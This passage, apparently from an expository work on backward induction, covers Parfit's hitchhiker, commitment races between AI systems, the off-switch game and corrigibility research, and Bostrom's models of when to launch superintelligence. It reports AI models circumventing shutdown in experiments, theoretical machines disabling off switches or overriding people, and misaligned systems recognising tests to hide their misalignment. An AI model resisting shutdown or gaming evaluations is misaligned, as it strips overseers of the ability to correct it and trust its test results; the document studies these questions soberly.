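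Edward McClennen and David Gauthier argue that a rational person can intend to drink the toxin and then drink it. On their view, being rational means deliberating in whatever way serves your concerns best overall. Someone who always picks the best act at the moment does worse in the toxin case than someone who sticks to plans that were worth making. By the same reasoning, the traveller should pay. The argument is stronger for him than for the person with the report, because her selves at different times disagree about what matters. Once in town, the traveller still thinks that living and paying is much better than dying in the desert, so his plan serves the goals he has then.

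He can't say that paying *now* serves those goals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many people find the advice to drink the toxin completely counterintuitive, and count it against the theory. Michael Bratman, who has a more cautious view of planning, asks whether a person will later regret abandoning the plan. This test seems to give different answers in the two problems. The procrastinator will regret putting off the report until the last Saturday, so she should stick to her plan. A traveller who has reached town and kept his $1,000 has nothing to regret, so Bratman's test gives him no obvious reason to pay.

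### Policies and predictions

Another answer is that the traveller should choose between policies instead of acts. If the driver predicts correctly, "pay after reaching town" gets him $999,000 and "keep the money" gets him nothing. Backward induction misses this because it treats her earlier prediction as independent of his choice in town.

Functional decision theory drops that assumption. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may run in more than one place. As the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* explains, the traveller in the desert predicts his later choice by running a model of how he will decide in town. If the procedure's output is "pay", he can truthfully say yes. He also pays under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the policy that looked best before it learned anything and keeps to it whatever it observes. A traveller who follows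 causal decision theory is left in the desert. So is one who follows evidential decision theory in its usual form, because in town he already knows that he has been rescued, so paying can't be evidence for it.

Policy choice has an advantage over resolute choice because it doesn't require the traveller to have made a plan. Even if he had never thought about promises before he got into the car, he would pay, because the driver's decision to rescue him depended on whether he would. If she would have rescued him whether or not he would pay, he would keep his money.

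Critics can reply that the traveller, once in town, isn't choosing a policy. His policy has already got him there, and he now only has to decide whether to pay. Defenders can answer that people who reason this way rarely reach town, but critics may accept that and still ask why it makes paying rational.

Parfit himself thought it doesn't. He argued that it can be rational to make yourself irrational, and gave the example of a man whose house is broken into by a robber, who threatens to shoot the man's children unless he opens his safe. The robber will probably kill them all anyway to avoid leaving witnesses. The man takes a drug that makes him briefly insane, and begs the robber to go ahead. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying. Taking the drug was rational, but what the man does under its influence is not. The traveller should likewise become someone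 who pays, if he can, and paying will then be an irrational act that comes from a disposition worth having.

Parfit argued that a theory does not refute itself by implying that people should become irrational. Under the theory, the traveller should also acquire the disposition that saves him, so if he stays selfish and dies, he has failed to follow it. In Parfit's harsher case, a man has enslaved his companion on an island by threatening to blow them both up, and he always carries out his threats. The companion escapes by making himself ignore all threats, which is a sensible risk. Then the bully forgets about the change and threatens to set off the bomb over a coconut. The companion refuses, knowing that they will both die. That refusal is hard to call rational, even though the disposition behind it was worth acquiring.

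Which of these views is right matters little to a traveller who can shape his character in advance, since each gets him to town. They differ in practice when he hasn't prepared, because Parfit's theory then gives him no reason to pay, and an observant driver leaves him behind. The drawback of policies that avoid this, as the coconut example shows, is that someone may have to carry them out after they have failed.

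### Committing first

The island would be even more dangerous if both men could fix their dispositions, because each would want to do so first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, generalises the difficulty to agents who choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent gives in to any credible threat when resisting would be worse, and makes threats whenever it expects the victim to give in. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses, the first to throw away the steering wheel wins.

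Problems arise when neither side can see what the other has done. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, gives an example in a research agenda from April 2026. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60 percent of some resource, but each needs time to verify the other's choice. Both may lock in the demand before either learns that the other has done the same.

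A simple model shows how bad this can get. Suppose two agents split 100 equally if neither commits. If only one commits to a demand d, the other accepts the remaining 100 − d. If both commit, they fight and get nothing. An agent who thinks the other will commit with probability p expects d(1 − p) from committing and (100 − d)p + 50(1 − p) from waiting. These are equal when p = (d − 50)/50, so there is an equilibrium in which both agents commit with that probability.

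| Demand each can lock in | Chance that each commits | Chance of a fight | Average payoff for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Both would get 50 if neither could commit. The more an agent can gain by committing alone, the more both of them lose.

Thinking faster doesn't necessarily help an agent move first in a commitment race. Kokotajlo argues that the order depends on how much each agent has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, much more than on clock time. An agent that works out what the other will do and then adapts has in effect moved second. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit while it still knows very little, which is also when it is most likely to commit to something foolish. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, since the agents would all do better if they all kept learning,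 but each gains by stopping early.

An agent that adopts an updateless policy is still in the race, because adopting the policy amounts to making many commitments at once, and the agent still has to decide how much to think beforehand. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad he had been unable to make the resolution binding.

Kokotajlo worries mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Two such systems might each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. If they use different formulas for a fair bargain, a request that one considers reasonable may seem like bullying to the other. They could meet years later and be locked into a war that neither wanted.

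One could object that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo replies that an AI might be able to change its own code to commit itself far more firmly than a person can, and might find it easier to prove that it had done so. Victims may also be less able to retaliate, and a reputation for giving in may matter less if an AI doesn't expect to meet other powerful agents. Another objection is that an AI foolish enough to fall for this argument would be too foolish to be dangerous. Kokotajlo hopes so but wouldn't count on it, and isn't certain that commitment races are a big problem.

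### Ways out of the race

An agent can make it unprofitable for others to lock in unfair demands by refusing them at random some of the time. Suppose the agent thinks an equal split of 100 is fair, and the other side has locked in a demand for 60. If the agent accepts with a probability just under 5/6, the other side expects slightly less than 50 and would have done better to ask for half. The same method works for any demand d above 50 if the agent accepts with a probability just under 50/d. It also avoids the certain disaster of Parfit's coconut, because the agent usually gives in.

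The method is weaker when the two sides disagree about fairness. If each thinks it deserves 60, each will accept the other's demand with a probability just under 40/60, and about a third of their bargains will fail. The agent also has to convince others in advance that it will refuse. Once an opponent has committed to a demand, refusing only loses the agent money, and a stubborn opponent may be hoping the agent will realize this and give in.

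Commitments can also depend on each other. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, consider two programs that play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and can read each other's code. If each ran the other to see what it would do, neither would finish. Their solution is a program that cooperates outright 1 percent of the time and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about a hundred steps on average, and both cooperate. In their game, mutual cooperation gives each program 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator earns 4. A program that always defects against this one averages only 0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.03 points, compared with 3 for mutual cooperation, so there is no reason to switch to defecting.

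That makes foresight useful to both sides, but each program must have access to the other's code before acting. It also works most neatly in the prisoner's dilemma, where the players can easily agree on a goal. When players want different bargains, they could write programs that cooperate only on incompatible terms. Conitzer and Oesterheld also describe a form of disarmament in which players take turns giving up options, and each checks the other's last step before taking the next. Disarmament can't always reach a good outcome, because a player may do better by stopping at some step.

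The Center on Long-Term Risk is working on a way to limit the damage without settling who gets what. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever their original strategies. For example, two agents could agree to simulate a war if their demands clash, and then honour the result. Suppose a real war over a prize worth 100 would destroy 80, and each side has an even chance of winning what remains. Each expects 10 from the real war and 50 from the simulated one, which destroys nothing. Neither has to lower its demands or accept the other's idea of fairness.

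Making war less destructive may encourage each side to demand more. Each side may therefore agree to do so only if it can verify that the other is demanding no more than it otherwise would have, which requires checking what the other would have done in a situation that never arose. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study an arrangement that is easier to verify. The players promise to act in the real game according to the result of a substitute game, which they play first, and anyone can check afterwards whether they kept the promise. Even deciding whether any such arrangement would leave the players better off can be computationally hard.

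One proposal is to give an AI a *surrogate goal*, something harmless that it cares about slightly more than its real goal, so that others will threaten the surrogate instead. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks this may work only if the AI adopts the surrogate goal before making any other bargaining commitments. Once the AI has locked in its demands, it may be too late to add one, so its designers also have a reason to hurry.

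## The off-switch game between a person and a machine

An off switch gives a person the last move against a machine that is about to do harm. But a machine that reasons backward will anticipate that move. A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable the switch first, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposes that a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone if it aimed to do what is best for the person while being unsure what that is.

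### Acting, waiting or switching off

The machine is considering a single action, such as booking a hotel. It can disable the switch and act at once, switch itself off, or tell the person its plan and wait for her to either allow the action or switch the machine off. She knows what the action is worth to her, but the machine doesn't. Both get that value if the action goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't.

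Suppose the machine thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The person moves last, so we solve her choice first. She allows the action if it is worth +10 and switches the machine off if it is worth −10. The machine's options are therefore worth:

- Acting: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching itself off: 0.
- Waiting: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

So the machine waits for the person to decide. Backward induction works here, even though a fact is hidden from the machine, because the person moves last and knows that fact, unlike in Coin Toss, where the last player couldn't see the coin.

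Waiting benefits the machine only because the person's choice depends on what the action is worth. If lightning switched the machine off 40 percent of the time, whether the action was good or bad, waiting would be worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, less than the 2 the machine could expect from acting.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person never makes mistakes, the machine does at least as well by waiting for her decision as by deciding alone. Let U be the value of the action. Waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0), because she blocks the action whenever U is below zero. If the machine decides alone, it can get only the larger of 0 and the average of U. Waiting is strictly better if the machine thinks the action could be good and could also be bad. The proof resembles the one showing that free information never lowers a decision-maker's expected payoff, which is why the walker in the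 Lake District might refuse to pay 2 for a forecast but would never refuse a free one.

The advantage of asking first shrinks as the machine becomes more confident that its action is good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates this with a hotel booking. If the booking's value could be anything from −40 to 60, with every value equally likely, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

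### When the person makes mistakes

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e, so the machine stops deferring once e passes 0.4. The machine would also be wrong with probability 0.4 if it acted on its own best guess. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, the machine should defer only to someone who is less likely to be wrong than it is. A machine that was 99 percent sure the action was good would override anyone who erred more than 1 percent of the time.

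Sometimes we would want a machine not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A common model has the person allow an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, find the exact threshold when the machine's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. It defers if

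|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β).

With a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 20, the machine defers as long as β is at most 20. A person with a β of 20 would allow an action worth −20 about 27 percent of the time. If the standard deviation is only 10, the limit on β falls to 5, and a person with a β of 5 would allow the same action only 2 percent of the time.

A machine with too little information about what people want can't tell which action to propose, so designers can't solve the problem simply by making it very uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to wait but lowered its value to the person, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

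### What the machine has to care about

The theorem assumes that the machine already aims to do what is best for the person. Being unsure what she wants is not enough to make it leave the switch alone. Suppose a machine gets 5 from acting, whatever the action is worth to her, and 0 if she switches it off. If it waits, she approves with probability 0.6, so waiting is worth only 3 to it, and it disables the switch. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls it a difficult open problem to get a machine to pursue a person's interests at all. A machine whose goals conflict with ours would need some other reason to leave the switch alone, such as a bargain.

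Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a much less encouraging theorem about agents in general. The agent works backward, predicting what it would get if someone pressed its shutdown button and what it would get if nobody did. If it prefers what it would get with the button unpressed, it tries to prevent anyone from pressing it. The proof also assumes that the agent doesn't mind tampering with the button as such.

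Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, accepts the mathematics but points out that a request to shut down is evidence. In the example above, before the machine hears from the person, it expects 2 from acting. Once she tells it to stop, it expects −10, so it prefers to be off. The two theorems are therefore compatible. In both, the machine does whatever it expects to be best, and a request changes what it expects only if it cares about the person's interests and trusts her judgement. Thorstad argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to show that machines would lack this concern. That seems fair as a point about the burden of proof, but the off-switch game doesn't show that machines would care about people's interests.

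### After the machine has learned

Even a machine with the right goal may not stay unsure. Suppose it watches the person and raises its probability that the action is good from 0.6 to 0.99. Acting is then worth 9.8 and waiting 9.9, so it will act if the delay reduces the payoff by more than 0.1. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes this a general objection. If a machine defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, it can do better by learning that from them and then no longer deferring.

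Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limit. In their game, the machine's only source of information is the person's decision about the switch. If the machine could learn the action's value in some other way, it could disable the switch, find out the value, and then decide. That would be worth 6, while waiting for a person who sometimes errs is worth 6 − 10e.

A person hardly needs the off switch if the machine has correctly learned what she wants, because it will then do only what she would have approved. She needs the switch in case the machine has become confident of something false, but a machine in that state has the same reason to stop deferring to her as one that is right.

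### Errors in the machine's model

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a case of this kind. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a machine learns a person's goals from her behaviour. In Carey's case, the machine can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky option's true value, but one machine in ten has a sign error in its code and counts the −50 as +54.

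The faulty machine is still unsure what the person wants and learns from her orders. But it would prefer the risky option whatever it learned, so it takes that option and ignores any order to shut down partway through. The disaster happens in 5 percent of cases and lowers her average payoff by 2.5. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, she loses on average whatever orders she gives.

Carey considers several repairs:

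- *Force the machine to obey shutdown orders.* The person can then ask for the safe option and shut down any machine that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty machine that foresees the order will avoid the point where the switch works, if it can find a way around.
- *Reward the machine for shutting down.* If the reward is large, machines that work properly shut down too, and the person gets nothing.
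- *Make the reward equal to what the machine would have got by continuing.* It then has no reason to avoid the switch, unless the way around offers some small gain of its own, such as spare parts from the switch.

Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately and that works even if the rest of the system is badly wrong. The machine should also have a slight incentive to keep the module. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't design one.

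All of this is consistent with the original theorem, which is about what looks best according to the machine's own beliefs. The dispute is over how accurate those beliefs will be. Carey argues that people want an off switch for cases where other safeguards have failed, so the switch shouldn't depend on the machine's model of human values being right.

Much smaller errors can matter if the machine is confident. Neth considers a machine that mishears the person's answer, taking yes for no or no for yes, with probability m. In the second hotel example, asking is then worth 40.5 − 41m, which is less than the 40 it gets by booking at once if m is above about 1.2 percent. Neth also notes that a machine can have reason to refuse free information if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or doubts that it will update its beliefs correctly.

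### When the machine knows more than the person

The original game assumes that the person knows everything the machine does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants to delete some files and has a program written for either the old or the new version of her operating system. She knows which system she has, and the machine knows which kind of program it is. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the program has these payoffs:

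| | Program for the old system | Program for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old system | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new system | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, she can't tell which program it has. The two possibilities are in the same information set, so she has to decide based on the averages. She refuses on the old system, where the average is −1, and approves on the new one, where it is 2. The average over all four cases is then (−1 + 5)/4 = 1.

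They do better if the machine runs the old program without asking and waits for the person's approval only when it has the new one. She still approves only on the new system, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The best plan has the machine bypass her half the time, even though both players want the same thing and she makes no mistakes.

If one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. Even so, Garber and colleagues show that telling the person more, or the machine less, can make the machine defer less often. By deferring, the machine signals something about what it has seen. When the person learns more, the most useful signal may change to one that requires the machine to defer less often.

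Letting the machine describe what it has seen can also make it defer less if it can send only a few different messages. If it can tell her everything, it can always defer. In the file example, she would then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of 2.

Bypassing the person can be worrying even though the machine does so only when that serves her better. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoffs in a model may not capture everything she cares about. Bypassing her also removes the chance to catch a faulty machine like Carey's, and the case for bypassing her is strongest when the machine knows far more than she does.

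Agrawal and colleagues show that machines that would each defer to a person when operating alone may not defer when they operate together. If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, the pair defers whenever each machine would defer alone. This can fail when the actions interact. Suppose a second machine's work raises the chance that the first machine's action is good from 0.6 to 0.8. A person who errs 30 percent of the time is reliable enough for the first machine to consult when that chance is 0.6, but not when it is 0.8.

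### Other reasons to keep the switch

Some later proposals don't rely on the machine being unsure what people want. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine separate safety goals, including keeping the off switch working, that take strict priority over its task. Nayebi proves that such a machine defers in a version of Garber and colleagues' game. But deferring can lower the average payoff, as in the file example, where a machine that always waited without describing the program would average 1 instead of 1.75.

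In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose a machine that tries to increase people's power without guessing what they want to do with it. They measure a person's power by how many different goals she could reach, on a scale where doubling the number adds 1. A working pause button doubles the number, because she can combine each of her other goals with having the machine paused or running. In small models, backward induction can find the machine's best policy exactly.

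In the paper's numerical example, the person has a power of 100 with the machine's help and 90 without it. Keeping the pause button working gains 1 but risks losing 10 while the machine is paused. The machine should therefore keep the button working if the chance that she presses it at each step is below roughly one in ten. In the paper's simulations, the threshold was about one in eleven.

A destroy button also adds 1, but if she pressed it, she would lose the machine's help forever. Under the approximate formula, if she pauses the machine 5 percent of the time, it keeps the destroy button only if her chance of pressing that button at each step is below about 0.1 percent. In most cases, the machine would therefore keep the pause button and disable the destroy button.

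Heitzig and Potham leave open whether this is undesirable, since the machine refuses only when it calculates that refusing leaves people with more power. But the machine would disable the pause button for the people most likely to use it. It also forms no beliefs about what they want, so it can't treat their wish to stop it as evidence that its help is unwelcome. In the original game, that evidence was the machine's main reason to defer.

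### Ideal agents and trained models

All these results describe ideal agents that calculate expected payoffs and choose the best option. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer, the design behind current language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether a trained model lets people switch it off.

Thorstad discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave thirteen models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned the models that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and answered further problems in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt also told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent only when the prompt said that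 shutdown had priority over everything else. All three models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

Thorstad finds the initial resistance unsurprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think anyone would mind if they finished it. Clearer instructions greatly reduced the resistance, which is what the off-switch game would predict for a machine that treats an order as evidence of what people want. A model that had simply learned to follow instructions would respond the same way. The two would behave differently if the order came from someone who seemed badly confused, because only the machine that treats orders as evidence would have a reason to carry on.

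## When to launch superintelligence

If designers can't rely on an off switch, much depends on when they launch a machine far more capable than people. Waiting gives them time to make it safer, but people keep dying of things it might have cured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. His models are stopping problems, like the house sale, except that the chance of success improves with time while the number of people left to benefit falls.

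### How long to wait

Bostrom starts by comparing launching now with never launching. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that medicine will hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. If x is the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97 percent.

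If safety work lowers the risk over time, the best wait is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)].

- t* is the wait in years that gives people alive today the highest life expectancy.
- p₀ is the probability that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work reduces that risk. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g).
- m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
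- m₁ is the yearly death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.

If the expression in brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by a tenth of its current level each year. Then r is 0.105, the expression in brackets is 0.5 × 0.1304/0.0243 = 2.68, and its logarithm is 0.987. Dividing by r gives a wait of 9.4 years.

| Wait | Chance of living to see the launch | Risk at launch | Life expectancy |
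|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 700 years |
| 5 years | 88% | 30% | 875 years |
| 9.4 years | 79% | 19% | 910 years |
| 20 years | 61% | 6% | 813 years |
| 30 years | 47% | 2% | 668 years |

After 9.4 years, another year of safety work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5 percent of the people still alive would die in that year, and each would lose an 81 percent chance of a very long life. The gain and the loss almost cancel out, so it is time to launch. This happens whenever the risk reaches about 19 percent, whatever it was at the start. Someone who starts with an 80 percent risk waits 13.8 years to reach that level, and someone who starts with a 15 percent risk launches at once.

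Slow safety progress can shorten the wait as much as fast progress does, because waiting achieves little when progress is slow. The next table shows this for an initial risk of 50 percent, and how the answer changes as Bostrom adds assumptions one at a time.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
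| Later years count less, by 3% a year | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
| Life after a successful launch is also twice as good | Launch now | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Extra years also matter less to those who have many | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

The recommended delay before launch is fairly stable if progress is fast, but if progress is slow it jumps from no delay to 29 years and back again, depending on assumptions about which reasonable people disagree. Bostrom advises readers not to focus on the exact numbers.

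Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls for a global ban on advanced AI, could accept the formula but dispute its inputs. According to Bostrom, they think catastrophe is almost certain but seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. With an initial risk of 99 percent, the formula gives a wait of 16 years if the risk falls 10 percent a year and 58 years if it falls 0.1 percent a year. If the risk never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

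However, if the risk is 95 percent and there is no progress, the best choice is to launch immediately, because a 5 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years, while not launching is worth 40. Anyone who finds this absurd has to reject more than the inputs. Discounting future years by 3 percent a year is enough to change the answer to never launching.

In Bostrom's more detailed models, the rate of safety progress can change over time. He expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system they could launch, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the work. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 0.3 years, 25 percent for the next year, 5 percent for the following five years and 2 percent after that. The best pause often ends exactly when progress slows. In this scenario, it lasts 1.3 years if the initial risk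 is 50 percent and 6.3 years if it is 80 percent or more. Bostrom uses the phrase "swift to harbor, slow to berth" to summarize the best approach in many scenarios, which is to reach a launchable system quickly and pause then, when a pause reduces risk the most.

### Deciding on the evidence

The formula requires the decision-maker to know the risk. In a later model, Bostrom assumes that the initial risk is unknown and equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent. Safety work lowers the risk as before, and the developers test the system each time that work removes another fifth of the remaining risk. The probability that the system fails a test equals its current risk. A system with a 90 percent risk usually fails and one with a 10 percent risk usually passes, but the tests are poor at distinguishing a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk.

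After each test, the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities of the seven levels. The state in the Bellman equation consists of these probabilities, called the belief state, and the date. Every 0.05 years, or about 18 days, the decision-maker either launches or waits. Bostrom sets a final date and solves the model on a computer by backward induction.

A small version of the problem can be solved by hand. Suppose a system is equally likely to be fairly safe, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, or dangerous, with an 80 percent risk. The developers can launch now, after one round of safety work, or after two. Each round halves the risk, but people die in the meantime, so the value of a successful launch falls from 100 to 90 after one round and to 80 after two. A catastrophe is worth 0.

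| | Launch now | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly safe system | 90 | 85.5 | 78 |
| Dangerous system | 20 | 54 | 64 |

The developers test the system once now and once after the first round. Since they must launch after the second round, their last decision comes after the second test. Waiting then gains 10 if the system is dangerous and loses 7.5 if it isn't, so they should launch if the chance that it is dangerous is below 43 percent.

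We can find that chance by counting outcomes for 2,000 such systems, half of them dangerous. In the first test, 900 of the fairly safe systems and 200 of the dangerous ones pass. By the second test the risks have halved, so 855 of those 900 pass again, along with 120 of the 200. Of the 975 systems that pass both tests, only 12 percent are dangerous. The same method gives the other rows.

| First test, second test | Chance that it is dangerous | Launch after one round | Launch after two rounds |
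|---|---|---|---|
| Pass, pass | 12% | 81.6 | 76.3 |
| Pass, fail | 64% | 65.3 | 69.0 |
| Fail, pass | 83% | 59.2 | 66.3 |
| Fail, fail | 98% | 54.5 | 64.2 |

The developers should therefore launch after one round if the system has passed both tests, and otherwise do the second round. If they follow this rule, waiting at the first decision is worth 80.2 after a pass, compared with 77.3 for launching at once. After a failure, waiting is worth 65.6 and launching at once is worth 27.8, so they should wait in both cases.

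Before any tests, this plan is worth 73.6, compared with 71 for the best fixed launch date, which is after two rounds. The tests help only because the developers are prepared to act on the results and more work would make a dangerous system safer. If the risk never fell, launching at once would be best whatever the results, since even a dangerous system has positive value in this example.

The solution to Bostrom's full model is also a policy for responding to evidence rather than a fixed launch date. If a launchable system already exists and progress follows the schedule described earlier, the average wait under the best policy is 1.4 years for systems that start with a 1 percent risk and 8.9 years for those that start with 99 percent. Testing raises the overall average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In a scenario with faster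 progress in the middle years, testing instead lowers the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent.

The gains are small, at most 3.6 percent of the total value in any scenario, partly because the tests are rare. On the slower schedule, only four come due in the first six years.

### Tests that the system recognises

A dangerous system fails these tests at a fixed rate, whatever it wants and whatever the developers will do with the result. But a system that prefers to be launched before anyone corrects it has a reason to pass, and can act on it if it recognises the test. In a footnote to *Full speed ahead!*, a critique of Bostrom and of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence may well hide its misalignment or its intelligence. He adds that a growing body of evidence, some of it from Anthropic, suggests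 that current systems are beginning to have the awareness needed to do this.

Suppose the dangerous system in the small example recognises both tests and always passes. Developers who don't suspect this will follow the plan above and launch after one round, when the risk is still 40 percent. Their plan is then worth 69.2 on average, less than the 71 they would get by ignoring the tests and doing two rounds of work.

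If they do suspect it, they will realize that a system that has passed twice is 54 percent likely to be dangerous, and they will do the second round. A failure would be reassuring, because only the fairly safe system ever fails. The tests then help very little, but they do no harm.

Tests are less informative if the dangerous system can sometimes recognize them, but they can still be useful. If it spots each of two tests with some probability, independently of the other, passing both still justifies launching after one round as long as that probability is below about two thirds. Developers can therefore gain something from making tests harder to distinguish from ordinary use, even if they can't prevent recognition entirely.

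Once the system responds strategically, what a pass means depends on how the system expects the developers to act afterward. This puts the developers in the same position as the player in Coin Toss who couldn't see the coin. Bostrom's backward induction avoids this problem only because he fixes the failure rates in advance.

### Where safety progress comes from

The models also assume the rate of safety progress is known, and a mistake about it can make waiting worse than launching immediately. Suppose someone waits 9.4 years because they expect the risk to start at 50 percent and fall by 10 percent a year, but it falls by only 1 percent a year. At launch the risk is still 46 percent, and life expectancy, measured from the start, is 612 years instead of the 700 from an immediate launch. They could change the plan once they saw how slowly the work was going, but they would need good tests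 to see that.

The benefit of a pause also depends on when it happens and what people do during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares pauses of the same length at different points in development. An early pause protects more of the models that follow, but its research findings lose value as capabilities advance. Researchers might also have learned more with the help of stronger models. A late pause leaves the earlier models less protected. In one example, a developer uses all of its 12-month lead to shift research computing to safety, and safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. Bostrom's argument for pausing late relies on this kind of acceleration, but he chooses the rates for his scenarios by judgement.

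### Who counts

All these calculations include only people alive now. Bostrom says so at the outset and leaves future generations for later work. Most objections on the forum LessWrong, where he also posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, concern this choice.

Jan Kulveit objected that the models leave out much of what living people want, such as for their children to have happy lives or for the world not to end. He wrote that, in the surgery comparison, it is as if a social planner decided on the operation without considering the patient's preferences. Oliver Habryka argued that the choice of ethical framework settles the answer before any modelling begins, and that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality.

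Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard this as the correct view all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that working out each part's implications separately is useful. Another commenter defended the focus on living people by citing falling birth rates and a survey in which participants, asked directly, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. This evidence shows at most that many people give future generations limited weight, so it doesn't answer Habryka's objection that the models give them no weight at all.

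Giving even a little weight to future generations makes the best wait much longer. One reader reran the simple model assuming people would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls 10 percent a year, the best wait for people now alive is 8 months, which gives them a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that extends the wait to 11 years and lowers the risk at launch from 19 to 6 percent. The same reader found an error in the published results. If the risk starts at 95 percent and falls 1 percent a year, the wait should be about 31 years, not 14.

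Earlier models counted only humanity's survival, not individual deaths. Bostrom cites one by Binder (2021), which weighs the risk of launching against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. It replaces m₀ with μ, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and the best time to launch is when the AI risk has fallen to μ/(μ + r). If the background risk is 0.1 percent a year and the AI risk starts at 50 percent and falls 10 percent a year, that happens after about 38 years, when the AI risk is just under 1 percent. Under Bostrom's assumptions, people alive today would then have a life expectancy of about 565 years instead of 910. Someone who counts future generations should still launch eventually, because any constant background risk would destroy humanity sooner or later.

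Not all economic models favour caution. Aschenbrenner (2020) argued that faster growth could raise humanity's long-run chance of survival by shortening the period when people can build doomsday technologies but aren't yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety.

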